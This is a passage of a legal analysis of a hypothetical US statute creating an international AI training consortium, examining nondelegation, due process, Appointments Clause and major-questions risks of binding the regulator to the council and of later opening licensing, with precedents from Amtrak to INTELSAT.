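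The Supreme Court disagreed because the FCC controls the administrator. The FCC appoints the administrator's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. If the rules are unclear, the administrator has to ask the FCC what they mean. The FCC can also revise the forecasts before it sets the charge.

The challengers pointed out that FCC regulations treat the charge as "deemed approved" after 14 days. Justice Kagan answered that by then the FCC has already reviewed the figures and published the charge, so the 14 days only give it another chance to change its mind. The challengers also complained that the FCC almost always accepts the administrator's figures, but Kagan considered this irrelevant as long as the figures can't take effect without the agency's approval. When an agency rarely objects, the reason may be that the administrator has consulted it informally beforehand, or that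 the task leaves little to argue about.

This would help a regulator that usually agreed with the consortium's council. It could adopt all 20 of the council's proposals if it were legally free to refuse them, but Clause 4 takes away that freedom. The regulator isn't deciding anything when it publishes the council's threshold, because it has no choice about signing the rule, though government lawyers might argue that having to publish the threshold means the regulator still has to approve it.

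The Court also rejected the theory that two lawful delegations can be unlawful in combination. A challenger therefore couldn't rely on combining weak complaints about clauses 2 and 4, though the complaint about clause 4 is strong enough by itself.

The justices differ on how much weight to give the private nondelegation doctrine. Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch said in 2022 that the Court should take up the subject in a suitable case. Justice Jackson wrote separately in 2025 that she doubted private nondelegation was an independent doctrine.

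### Amtrak and the racehorses

A 2008 law let Amtrak, the national passenger railway, write performance standards jointly with a federal agency. Freight railways own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and the standards could expose them to penalties for delaying Amtrak's trains. If Amtrak and the agency couldn't agree, an arbitrator could set the standards.

The freight railways sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2015. It treated Amtrak as part of the government because the government controlled its board, set its goals and supervised its budget, even though Amtrak wasn't a government agency under the statute.

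In 2016 the freight railways won again, this time on due process grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress may not let a self-interested body regulate its competitors, even if that body belongs to the government. Two years later the court let the joint standards stand without the arbitrator, because Amtrak could no longer impose anything the federal agency opposed.

The 2016 ruling is a serious problem for clause 4. Under it, the consortium could persuade a court that it is an official body and still lose because of its conflict of interest. The ruling binds only federal courts in Washington, but companies often challenge federal agencies there.

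Cases about horseracing show how much control an agency needs over a private body that proposes rules. In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety. At first the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reject a proposal only if it was inconsistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this was too little control because the FTC couldn't question the Authority's policy choices. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules itself, and both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits then accepted the rulemaking system.

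The two courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC first. The Fifth Circuit found that the FTC's power to review penalties comes too late, since a penalty normally takes effect as soon as the Authority imposes it. The Sixth Circuit accepted the system, partly because the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission. Parties in both cases have petitioned the Supreme Court, and the Congressional Research Service reported on September 8, 2026, that their petitions were still pending.

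For rulemaking, these cases support a working test of whether the federal agency can refuse the outsider's proposal, for its own policy reasons, before the proposal binds anyone. Under clause 4, the regulator can't. If the statute also let the consortium's inspectors fine American companies, the dispute over horseracing enforcement would be relevant too.

### Is an international body private?

The consortium wouldn't be part of the US government under the test in the Amtrak cases. If the United States had one vote out of twelve on the council, it couldn't control the council's decisions or choose most of its members. Giving the council an intelligible principle therefore wouldn't be enough for the statute to survive, though it could be enough for a federal agency.

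But the consortium isn't a private business either, and the Court has let Congress rely on other governments. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), it upheld a law that applies each state's current criminal law on federal land within that state, including laws the state passed after Congress acted. In *United States v. Mazurie* (1975), it let a Native American tribe regulate alcohol sales on its reservation, stressing that the tribe already had some authority of its own over the subject. The consortium's council, by contrast, would have only the authority over a company in Seattle that the treaty and Congress gave it.

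Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* quotes the law professor Julian Ku, who sees a more basic difference. States and private organisations are subject to other federal controls, he argues, but international organisations are largely independent of them. If a state misused its power under the 1958 decision, Congress could override the state's law and federal courts could hear a challenge to it. Congress could repeal clause 4, but it couldn't order the council to reconsider a vote.

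### The pesticide case

The closest ruling on an international body is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It concerned the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The treaty gave wealthy countries until 2005 to stop producing and using methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil. Because some farmers had no good substitute, the treaty allowed exemptions for "critical uses" that its member countries agreed on at their meetings. Congress had allowed EPA to grant such exemptions to the extent consistent with the treaty.

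The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons for 2005. The member countries deadlocked in November 2003 and had to call a special meeting the following March. There they approved 8,942 tons of critical uses, of which 7,659 could come from new production. They also decided that countries should take existing stocks into account and allow new production only after taking all feasible steps to reduce the need for it.

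EPA authorized the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that this broke the conditions in the countries' decisions. American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the year's whole allocation, but EPA hadn't subtracted them from new production and had let other users draw on them. The group's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of skin cancer.

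The group argued that Congress had told EPA to follow the treaty and the treaty let the countries decide on exemptions, so their decisions must limit EPA's power. The court rejected that argument, holding that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal judges couldn't enforce them.

Judge Randolph explained that the group's reading would raise serious constitutional problems. Either Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or it would have allowed countries to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He found it more plausible that the United States had made a continuing political commitment, which other countries could enforce only through negotiation. The treaty stated no conditions for the exemptions, so the later decisions filled a gap instead of interpreting an unclear term.

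He compared this to a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

The court avoided the constitutional question and limited its conclusion to decisions that countries make "without congressional action" after joining a treaty. Judge Edwards stressed in a concurrence that the ruling was narrow and left open whether the judgments of an international court could bind American judges.

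The consortium's lawyers couldn't avoid the constitutional question in the same way. The Clean Air Act never stated that the countries' decisions were binding on EPA, whereas clause 4 requires the regulator to follow the council. A judge can't read that requirement as a political commitment, and would have to decide whether it is constitutional. Clear drafting protects clause 3 from the major questions doctrine, but in clause 4 it exposes the statute to the challenge that the D.C. Circuit avoided.

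The same Act also helps the consortium because it defines the Montreal Protocol to include later "adjustments", which the member countries can adopt without a new treaty or Senate vote. Congress has therefore tied American law to some future international decisions before. However, the court mentioned this only in passing, and when the countries adjusted the deadline for methyl bromide in 1997, Congress responded with a statute that tied EPA to the treaty's schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998.

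### The UN and American drug law

The Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law, is closer to clause 4. Normally the government must study a drug and make specific findings before restricting it. But section 811(d)(1) provides that if a treaty in force in October 1970 requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General "shall" do so without those findings or the usual procedures. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) carries out this duty.

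The main treaty the section covers is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. When the World Health Organization recommends controlling a drug, a United Nations commission can add it to the treaty's lists by majority vote. In 2015, for example, it added a synthetic opioid called AH-7921. The DEA then placed the drug in Schedule I, its strictest category, without inviting public comment. This made unauthorized possession a federal crime.

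Critics argue that this provision goes too far because it lets foreign officials decide what Americans can go to prison for and gives the DEA no power to refuse. The government can reply that Congress agreed to control dangerous drugs, that the treaty limits what the commission may add, and that the Attorney General still chooses the American schedule. This reply is only partly convincing, since the Attorney General can choose a drug's schedule but can't decide whether to control the drug at all.

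No court has struck the provision down in more than fifty years. That gives clause 4 some support, but it is weak evidence of constitutionality because courts haven't examined the practice. The UN commission is also a better candidate for this power than the consortium's council, because the commission doesn't sell the drugs it votes on.

For a second drug treaty, signed in 1971, Congress gave American officials more of a say. If the health secretary thinks a UN decision goes too far, the secretary can ask the State Department to limit American acceptance of it or to seek a review. Congress could include a similar procedure in an AI statute.

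### Must the Senate agree first?

McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, argues that international bodies can make decisions with direct force in American law, but only if a treaty authorizes it, which requires the agreement of the president and two-thirds of the Senate. McGinnis favors this stricter requirement because Americans can't easily observe or control an international body, and undemocratic governments may influence it.

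His main historical evidence is the Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Britain. The treaty set up a commission to make final decisions about what Americans owed to British creditors. The Senate had approved only the American commissioners, who were a minority. Opponents complained that the treaty created a court unknown to American law. Alexander Hamilton defended it as a proper use of the treaty power, which he thought safe because so many senators had to consent.

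In *The Importance of the Legislature* (2022), Senator Mike Lee agrees that an ordinary statute can't submit the United States to an international decision-making body. Recent practice is less strict. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, even though the agreement let panels with members from two countries issue binding decisions on certain import duties. McGinnis accepts that his theory casts doubt on those panels.

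The consortium would have a treaty, so it would meet McGinnis's main condition. But the treaty might require only that governments follow the council's decisions, leaving each country to pass its own laws. Whether Congress can then use a statute to make those decisions binding on private people is, for McGinnis, a separate question. It would be safest for the treaty itself to state that the council's thresholds have direct legal force in the United States, but many senators would object.

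Even then, McGinnis's theory wouldn't resolve the complaint about competitors. He accepts that treaties must respect the Bill of Rights, which includes the right to due process. If the 2016 Amtrak ruling is correct, two-thirds of the Senate can't consent to a self-interested regulator on behalf of the regulated companies.

*Medellín's Clear Statement Rule* (Ku, 2008) presents a milder solution to the problem of international delegation, which is to require clear language before an international body's decisions become binding in American courts. The requirement comes from *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners whom American police hadn't told of their right to contact their consulate. The treaties didn't clearly make such rulings binding in American courts, and the president couldn't make them binding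 on his own. Requiring clear language would make legislators notice what they were giving away without banning them from doing it. Clause 4 would meet this requirement because it says "must follow".

A student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), opposes any special test for international delegations. It argues that countries often can't solve shared problems unless they leave some decisions for later, as they did with methyl bromide. It also argues that judges are poorly placed to work out which of these arrangements are worthwhile, so they should apply the same lenient test they use for delegations to federal agencies. The note criticises the D.C. Circuit for reading clear language narrowly to avoid a delegation that would have raised little concern if it were domestic.

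This theory is the most favourable to the consortium, but clause 4 might fail even under it. The ordinary test still requires an intelligible principle, and the example statute gives the council no guidance on where to set the threshold. According to the note, an international body with unlimited power to amend its own treaty may lack such a principle. Congress would need to add a standard for the council, such as the formula for better algorithms, and the treaty would need to contain it too. The note deals only with nondelegation, so it does not answer the due process objection.

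Guzman and Landsidle, in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008), think the debate exaggerates the problem, because countries rarely give international bodies significant power. McGinnis replies that they overlook the North American trade panels and that such arrangements will become more common. If Guzman and Landsidle are right that significant delegations are rare, clause 4 is harder to defend, because the government has few precedents for letting a foreign-controlled council decide which American companies may stay in business.

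### Who appointed the council?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, courts or heads of departments appoint less senior ones. The clause applies to anyone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under US law.

A challenger would argue that members of the consortium's council fit this description. They would hold lasting positions, and their votes would determine who breaks federal law by training a model. Yet other governments would choose nearly all of them. Having the Senate confirm the American member wouldn't help much, because the other eleven could outvote that person.

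Defenders of international bodies answer that their members hold office under international law, not US law. McGinnis finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain how those members can change Americans' rights under US law. He argues that the treaty power allows it, as with the Jay Treaty commission. But that commission settled particular claims, while clause 4 would let the council make general rules for a whole industry.

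The president would appoint the regulator's director, who would sign every rule, but under clause 4 the director would only be passing on the international body's decisions. The director's signature would be a good answer to the objection if the director had a real choice, because the body would then only be giving advice, and people who only give advice aren't officers.

### What if Congress leaves out clause 4?

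Without clause 4, a regulator might try to achieve the same result by announcing that it would adopt every threshold the council chose. That would conflict with *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). In that case, Congress had told the FCC to decide when large local telephone companies must rent parts of their networks to competitors, and the FCC left much of that decision to state regulators.

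The D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency may generally delegate work to its own staff, but needs authority from Congress to delegate decisions to outsiders, including other governments. Otherwise it becomes unclear who is responsible, and the outsiders may not share the agency's aims. Agencies can still ask outsiders for facts and advice.

Clause 4 would provide the statutory authority that the FCC lacked. But opponents could still challenge that authority under the Constitution, and a clear instruction from Congress is no defence to that challenge.

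### Four ways to write clause 4

Congress could give the council less power and still take its views seriously. The table ranks four designs from the most to the least likely to fail in court. The rankings are predictions, because no court has tested any of these designs for an AI regulator.

| Design | What the regulator can do | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision: the regulator must follow the council | Publish and enforce the decision | Very high |
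| Veto: the regulator needs the council's consent to change a rule | Propose a change, or keep the current rule | Substantial |
| Presumption: the regulator adopts the decision unless it gives reasons for rejecting it | Accept, change or reject the decision | Low if it may reject on policy grounds |
| Advice: the regulator must consider the council's view and respond | Make its own decision | Very low |

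Clause 4, as currently written, makes the international body's decisions binding, and it fails the working test. The foreign-affairs cases do little to support it, because they allow broad grants of power to the president, who is an American official. To uphold the clause, a court would have to accept a grant of power to an international body with no American majority, no statutory guidance and a commercial interest in the result.

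A veto is safer because the council couldn't impose anything new on an American company. If it withheld consent, the threshold Congress had chosen would stay in force. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which federal tobacco inspection rules took effect in a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for them. In the 2018 Amtrak ruling, the court also accepted a body that could block the agency but not overrule it.

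McGinnis takes a stricter view of vetoes. He argues, for example, that Congress couldn't make the president's power to rescue certain companies depend on the heads of certain banks first declaring the rescue to be in the public interest, because voters wouldn't know whom to blame. President George W. Bush objected similarly to a law on diamond imports that could take effect only with approval from the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council. He interpreted the requirement as leaving the decision to him.

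The consortium's veto would also be harder to defend than that of the tobacco growers, who were voting on rules for their own market. If smaller training runs turned out to be harmless, the council could still keep rivals from doing them by refusing to let the regulator raise the threshold. It could also block stricter safety conditions for its own laboratories. Congress could remove the worst of these problems by limiting the veto to reductions in the threshold and letting the regulator tighten safety conditions alone.

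Under a presumption, the regulator would start from the council's decision but could reject it. The horseracing cases show that the grounds for rejection are crucial. If the regulator could reject a decision only for conflicting with the treaty, it would have about as little control as the FTC had under the original Act. The statute should instead let the regulator choose another rule whenever its own evidence shows that rule would better protect the public. The statute should also require the regulator to act before a council decision takes effect. A clause that turned the council's decisions into law if the regulator did not act within 60 days would be risky, because in the telephone case the FCC had already reviewed and published the charge before the 14 days began.

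Limiting the council to advice carries the least risk, since it closely follows the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite*. The consortium's commercial interest would matter much less, because businesses routinely lobby their regulators. The regulator would still need its own intelligible principle for the threshold, and it would have to give reasons beyond the fact that the council recommended it.

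The drawback is that if the treaty requires every member to adopt the council's decisions, an American regulator that rejects one may put the United States in breach. Negotiators could avoid this by letting a member opt out of a decision within a fixed period, as the 1971 drug treaty partly does. Other governments would probably ask for the same right, and a threshold that any member could refuse would be less useful for stopping dangerous training worldwide. Alternatively, Congress could vote on the council's important decisions itself, as it did when it wrote the methyl bromide schedule into law. That would remove the delegation, but it would work only if Congress could act as quickly as the technology changed.

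## May the regulator later open licensing to others?

A monopoly that makes sense in 2028 may not make sense in 2040. The consortium might fall apart, or safety testing might improve enough that there is little reason to exclude other developers. Clause 5 offers three versions of a power to license them. The regulator may do so whenever it sees fit (version a), on finding that conditions listed in the statute hold (version b), or only after Congress approves by joint resolution (version c).

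Version (b) is contingent legislation, in which Congress makes the rule and an official decides only whether the facts that trigger it exist. The Supreme Court approved this kind of law more than two centuries ago.

### A cargo from Liverpool

In 1809 Congress banned imports from Britain and France, which were at war with each other and interfering with American shipping. The ban expired in May 1810, and Congress replaced it with an offer to both countries. If one stopped violating America's neutral trade, the president would proclaim that fact. If the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against that country alone. President Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had complied. Britain had not, so the ban on British goods revived on February 2, 1811.

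The brig Aurora left Liverpool in December and reached New Orleans in February, where officials seized its cargo. The claimant's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. In *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora* (1813), Justice Johnson of the U.S. Supreme Court answered briefly that Congress could revive a law conditionally as well as outright. He did not ask whether President Madison was right about France, although historians generally think Napoleon had misled the president.

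The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller explanation in *Field v. Clark* (1892). An 1890 tariff law let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides duty-free. If the president considered another country's duties on American products "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend duty-free entry for these goods from that country. Congress had already set the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee. The Court upheld the law because the president had to act once he found unequal treatment. He could choose only how long the suspension lasted.

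Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller disagreed with that part of the decision. Lamar wrote that the 1810 law defined the event that would revive the ban, but the 1890 law let the president decide what counted as unreasonable. He was right that this decision takes judgment as well as observation. Because the majority accepted that use of judgment anyway, the case helps an AI regulator, which would also need judgment to find that a laboratory is secure.

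The majority relied on a long list of earlier statutes. One of them, from 1866, is a good model for version (b). Congress banned all cattle imports, gave keeping out disease as its reason, and let the Treasury secretary lift the ban for any country once he determined that its cattle would not spread infection.

### "When it sees fit"

That list also includes a law similar to version (a). In 1799 Congress let President Adams lift a ban on trade with France if he considered it "expedient and consistent with the interest of the United States", which is hardly more specific than "when it sees fit". But the law dealt with foreign trade during a naval conflict, and it gave the power to the president. The Court cited it as evidence of what Congress had long done and was not deciding a challenge to it. For domestic laws, the 1935 hot oil case weighs against version (a).

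A judge who followed Justice Kagan's method might save version (a), like clause 2, by reading a limit into it. If Congress created the monopoly for safety, the regulator could end it only when doing so was safe. Justice Gorsuch would probably reject this reading too.

Challengers would have a second argument from *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let a president sign a bill and then, within five days, cancel individual spending items or tax breaks in it. President Clinton cancelled a provision that would have spared New York from repaying as much as $2.6 billion in Medicaid funds. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had in effect repealed part of a statute. A repeal requires both houses to pass a bill and the president to have a chance to sign or veto it.

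The government had relied on *Field*. Justice Stevens answered that the 1890 law required the president to act if certain events happened after Congress voted, and that in acting he carried out Congress's policy. Under the 1996 law, a president who disagreed with Congress could cancel an item on the same facts Congress had just considered, and he never had to cancel anything.

Version (a) has the same weaknesses. The regulator could license five American companies a week after the statute took effect, even if nothing had changed except perhaps its director. The government would reply that Congress wrote clauses 3 and 5 together, so a regulator who used clause 5 would be following the statute rather than repealing it. Some judges have accepted similar arguments. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Chertoff* (2007), a federal judge in Washington let the homeland security secretary waive environmental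 laws to build a border barrier, because the laws remained in force everywhere else. Clause 3 would likewise still exclude other laboratories if the regulator admitted one. But if the regulator admitted everyone, clause 3 would have no effect, and the comparison with *Clinton* would be much stronger.

Version (b) avoids most of this, but it could cause trouble because under clause 5 the regulator "may" widen eligibility. The regulator could find that every condition was met and still refuse, or admit one company and turn away an equally safe rival. The Court in *Field* stressed that the president had a duty to act. Congress would make version (b) legally safer by changing "may" to "must".

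It also matters who makes the finding. If the regulator makes it, a court can check whether the evidence supports it. Courts review a president's findings much less closely, partly because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the president. A presidential finding would therefore be harder to overturn, but the consortium and its member governments would have less protection against a president who simply wanted to end the monopoly.

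### A power to "modify"

If Congress leaves out clause 5 and, like many drafters, adds a general power to "modify any requirement of this Act", the regulator might try to use that power to license other developers. The Supreme Court interpreted almost the same words in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994).

When Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, AT&T had a virtual monopoly on telephone service. To stop it from overcharging or favouring some customers, the Act required long-distance companies to file their rates with the FCC and charge only those rates. By the 1980s AT&T had competitors, and the FCC thought the filing requirement was now hindering competition. It made filing optional for every long-distance company except AT&T, relying on its power to "modify any requirement" of the Act's filing section.

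The Court ruled against the FCC, five to three. Justice Scalia, whose opinion FindLaw reproduces, wrote that "modify" means to change moderately. The FCC could change the form of the filings, and perhaps excuse a company in limited circumstances. But filing was central to this part of the Act, and the FCC had dropped it for companies serving about 40% of long-distance customers. Scalia conceded that this might be a better system, but wrote that Congress had not enacted it.

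The government's position put no obvious limit on the power to modify. At oral argument, its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the FCC could, for good reasons, excuse every company from filing. A lawyer for the AI regulator would face the same question about limits, because if the power to modify covers one commercial rival, it would seem to cover all of them.

Justice Stevens's dissent is the best argument for the regulator. He thought the FCC had kept to the Act's purpose of controlling a monopolist, and had only stopped applying a rule to companies without monopoly power. The number of long-distance companies had grown from 12 in 1982 to 482 a decade later, and Congress could hardly have wanted the FCC to ignore that. An AI regulator could similarly argue that it was serving the statute's safety purpose under new conditions. But the majority held that agencies must follow the means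 Congress chose as well as its ends, and clause 3 makes the monopoly the statute's means of achieving safety.

Congress fixed the FCC's problem by giving it a different power. Under a section of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, quoted in Lightwave's *The politics of regulatory discretion*, the commission "shall forbear" from applying a regulation if it finds that the rule is no longer needed to keep charges fair or to protect consumers, and that dropping it is in the public interest. The FCC then forbade most long-distance companies to file rates. The D.C. Circuit had struck down that policy in 1985, when the FCC had only its power to modify, but the court upheld it under the new section in April 2000, according to Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *IXCs Must Cancel Tariffs* (2000). Like version (b), the 1996 section depends on listed findings, but it also requires the agency to act on them.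 Version (b) would do that only if Congress changed "may" to "must".

### The student loan plan

Adding the word "waive" would help the regulator only a little. The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules so that a national emergency doesn't leave borrowers worse off. In 2022 the Biden administration relied on it to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers, or $20,000 for those who had received need-based grants. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) puts the total at about $430 billion.

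The Supreme Court rejected the plan in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act* (2023), the majority gave "modify" the same modest meaning as in *MCI*. The majority accepted that the secretary could waive a particular requirement, as earlier secretaries had done when they let students take leave without a written request. But the existing law cancelled loans only in cases such as death, disability or the closure of a school. The Court held that the administration had created a new programme by waiving those conditions and writing new ones based on income.

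An AI regulator with a power to "waive or modify" would have to do the same thing to end the monopoly, waiving the rule that only the consortium is eligible and then writing its own rules about who else is. Excusing a university that wants to train one weather model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold, would look much more like an ordinary waiver, because clause 3 would still govern everyone else.

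Dissenting for three justices, Kagan objected that the majority had read each verb in the phrase separately and too narrowly. She argued that Congress had passed the Act for emergencies nobody could predict, so it must have meant to give the secretary broad power. Her argument would be weaker for an AI statute with no emergency provision.

### Does the doctrine apply to loosening a rule?

The major questions cases before *Nebraska* mostly involved agencies that imposed new burdens, such as emission limits or vaccination. The Biden administration argued in that case that the doctrine should have less force when an agency gives people a benefit, but the Court disagreed. A regulator therefore couldn't escape the doctrine just because opening licensing to others would give companies more freedom.

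There is still a reasonable argument for treating a decision to widen licensing more leniently. Debt cancellation would have cost taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas a new AI licence costs the Treasury very little. Gorsuch has also defended the doctrine partly as a protection against agencies that intrude on people's lives, and a company that receives a licence is freer than before. But his main reason is that Congress makes the laws, and an agency violates that principle as much by cancelling a law without permission as by inventing one. Justice Barrett would ask what a sensible reader would expect, and someone reading a statute built around a single licensee would not expect a general power of modification to cover ending the monopoly.

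Versions (a) and (b) each state explicitly that the regulator can admit other developers, which answers both points. A court that demanded clear authorization would have it. The major-questions doctrine is a serious threat mainly to a regulator that has to rely on a vaguer clause for its power to open licensing to others.

Even an explicit power becomes riskier if the regulator doesn't use it for decades. Suppose it first uses version (b) in 2050. By then the consortium may run models that hospitals and power grids depend on, and other governments may have dismantled their own programmes in reliance on the treaty. Opponents would point to 22 years of refusals and to failed bills in Congress that would have ended the monopoly. Roberts gave weight to such evidence in the power plant case. In *Nebraska*, too, the Court noted that no secretary had used the HEROES Act for anything similar in the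 19 years since Congress passed it.

The regulator would answer that Congress wrote version (b) for use later, once circumstances had changed. That is a good answer if the statute sets specific conditions for the change. If it required only "adequate safety", opponents could argue that the regulator had understood the phrase one way for 22 years and had now changed its mind. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to publish a decision every two years on whether the conditions are met. A finding that they are met would be much easier to defend if the regulator had regularly explained why they previously were not.

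### How the satellite monopoly ended

The United States had a similar experience with communications satellites. In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company to own and operate the American part of a worldwide satellite system. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz, 1986), the government wanted a single system because it considered satellite service a natural monopoly. There was also concern that separately controlled regional systems would restore a few powers' dominance over communications. In 1964 the United States and other countries founded the organisation that became INTELSAT to run the system. Comsat managed it at first and owned the American share.

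The 1962 Act allowed additional satellite systems if the national interest required them. It did not define the national interest or require any specific findings of fact. For two decades the United States nevertheless opposed separate international systems, even when European governments wanted them. But the FCC concluded in 1970 that it could license private companies to run domestic satellites, as the opinion in *Network Project v. Federal Communications Commission* recounts.

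In March 1983, a company called Orion applied to the FCC to run its own satellites across the Atlantic, and four more applicants followed over the next 15 months. According to *The New Cable-TV Act*, an article from the time, the FCC held the applications at the Reagan administration's request while officials worked out a policy. In November 1984, President Reagan declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". The document is a few sentences long and gives no reasons. In it, Reagan instructed the secretaries of state and commerce to tell the FCC what criteria would keep the United States within its obligations to INTELSAT.

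Those criteria protected most of INTELSAT's income. The new companies could only sell capacity or lease it long term, and the FCC could not let them connect to the public telephone network except in emergencies, so they could carry television broadcasts or a bank's internal data but not ordinary calls. Each also needed approval from a foreign government at the other end of its service, and the United States had to consult INTELSAT about whether the new system would cause it significant economic harm. In July 1985 the FCC concluded that separate systems would benefit users without causing such harm and conditionally authorized the first ones. That same year Congress required by law that any new system meet Reagan's conditions.

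The FCC then relaxed the restrictions in stages. Before one step, Commissioner James Quello complained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* that the FCC was making a significant change without asking the public for comment. The restrictions that remained after that step were due to end in January 1997. By March 1996, the FCC was saying in the Federal Register that the ban on telephone connections had applied "initially".

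Congress completed the process with the ORBIT Act of 2000, which let American customers buy capacity from INTELSAT directly instead of through Comsat and set deadlines for turning INTELSAT into a private company. The FCC prepared for privatization that year by licensing the new company, Intelsat LLC, to operate 17 existing satellites and launch 10 more.

This history helps defend clause 5. Congress favoured one company, linked it to an international body, and provided for exceptions in the same statute. The executive used the provision for exceptions 22 years later, and Congress accepted the result. The words "national interest" were also much closer to version (a) than to version (b).

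But no court appears to have decided whether those words gave enough guidance, so the precedent is evidence of what Congress and presidents thought they could do, like the statutes listed in *Field*. It also involved a smaller legal step than opening frontier training to others would. Clause 3 bans everyone except the consortium from frontier training, whereas the 1962 Act did not ban everyone except Comsat from operating satellites, and the FCC already had a general power to license radio stations. The president also made the key decision himself, on a matter that involved more than a hundred other countries. An AI regulator that acted alone under version (a) would have much less support from foreign-affairs law.

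The INTELSAT agreement also made the change easier, because it set out a procedure for members that wanted separate systems. The United States could therefore open the market without leaving the organisation. If the AI treaty had no such procedure, the regulator could lawfully license an American rival under clause 5 and still put the United States in breach of the treaty.

### Leaving the decision to Congress

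Version (c) removes the delegation problem because Congress makes the final decision. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal use this approach in their proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme. A developer that released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

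The bill would not license training, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on it since its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025. But the bill's requirement for congressional approval would work equally well for clause 5. The regulator would study whether to admit other developers and send Congress a proposed rule. Once Congress approved the rule, a company that objected would be challenging Congress's own decision, and neither the nondelegation doctrine nor the major questions doctrine would help it much.

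Congress can't let one house decide alone. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, to remain in the United States. A statute let either house of Congress overrule such decisions, and the House overruled this one. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional because the House had changed Chadha's legal rights. That made its action legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the president.

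Justice White protested that nearly 200 statutes contained similar vetoes, and that Congress needed them to control the broad powers it gave to agencies. His concern applies to clause 5, because a Congress that trusted the regulator to judge safety but not to end the monopoly might want to let it widen eligibility unless the Senate objected within 60 days. Congress can't do that after *Chadha*. If it tried, a court could remove the veto and leave the regulator's power in place, as the Court did in that case, and version (a) would then have no check on it.

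Version (c) is slower, because a minority of senators can usually block a vote and a president who favours the consortium can veto the resolution. If a quarrel among its members stopped the consortium from training models, and Congress took two years to approve another developer, nobody could lawfully do frontier training in the United States in the meantime. Congress could shorten the wait by adopting rules that require a vote within, say, 90 days, without amendments or a filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements. But either house can change its own rules, so the deadline would hold only as long as a majority in each house wanted to keep it.

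Delay is less of a problem when opening licensing to others than when changing the threshold in clause 2. If smaller models turn out to be dangerous, every month of delay adds to the risk, whereas a safe laboratory that waits a year for a licence mostly loses money. Other governments might welcome the delay, because it would make the American commitment harder to reverse.

Version (c) gives the regulator no more power than it would have without clause 5, since Congress can always amend its own statute. Its practical benefits are a faster procedure and evidence prepared by an agency. Under this version, the monopoly continues if Congress does nothing. The testing programme in S. 2938, by contrast, would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the same rule applied to clause 3, the monopoly would end if a divided Congress failed to act. Everyone else would then need a licensing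 system to apply to, because the ban in clause 1 would otherwise still exclude them.

| Version of clause 5 | Majority's nondelegation test | Gorsuch's test | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) When the regulator sees fit | Uncertain | Probably fails | A new administration could end the monopoly without new evidence |
| (b) On listed findings | Passes if the conditions are definite | Probably passes | The conditions may become outdated |
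| (c) After a joint resolution | Passes, because Congress decides | Passes | Congress may never vote |

These are predictions. Congress could also combine two of the versions. It could require a joint resolution to end the monopoly and then let the regulator judge individual applicants against listed conditions, much as it did for nuclear power in 1954.

### A sample clause

A version (b) with measurable conditions might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

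- (1) The regulator must make a developer eligible for a licence if it finds that:
  - (A) in the latest annual trial, the safety tests listed in this Act detected at least 95 of 100 dangerous abilities that government scientists had deliberately trained into sample models;
  - (B) a government team tried twice in the past year to steal model weights from the developer and failed both times;
  - (C) the developer has demonstrated that it can stop a training run and disable every copy of the model within one hour; and
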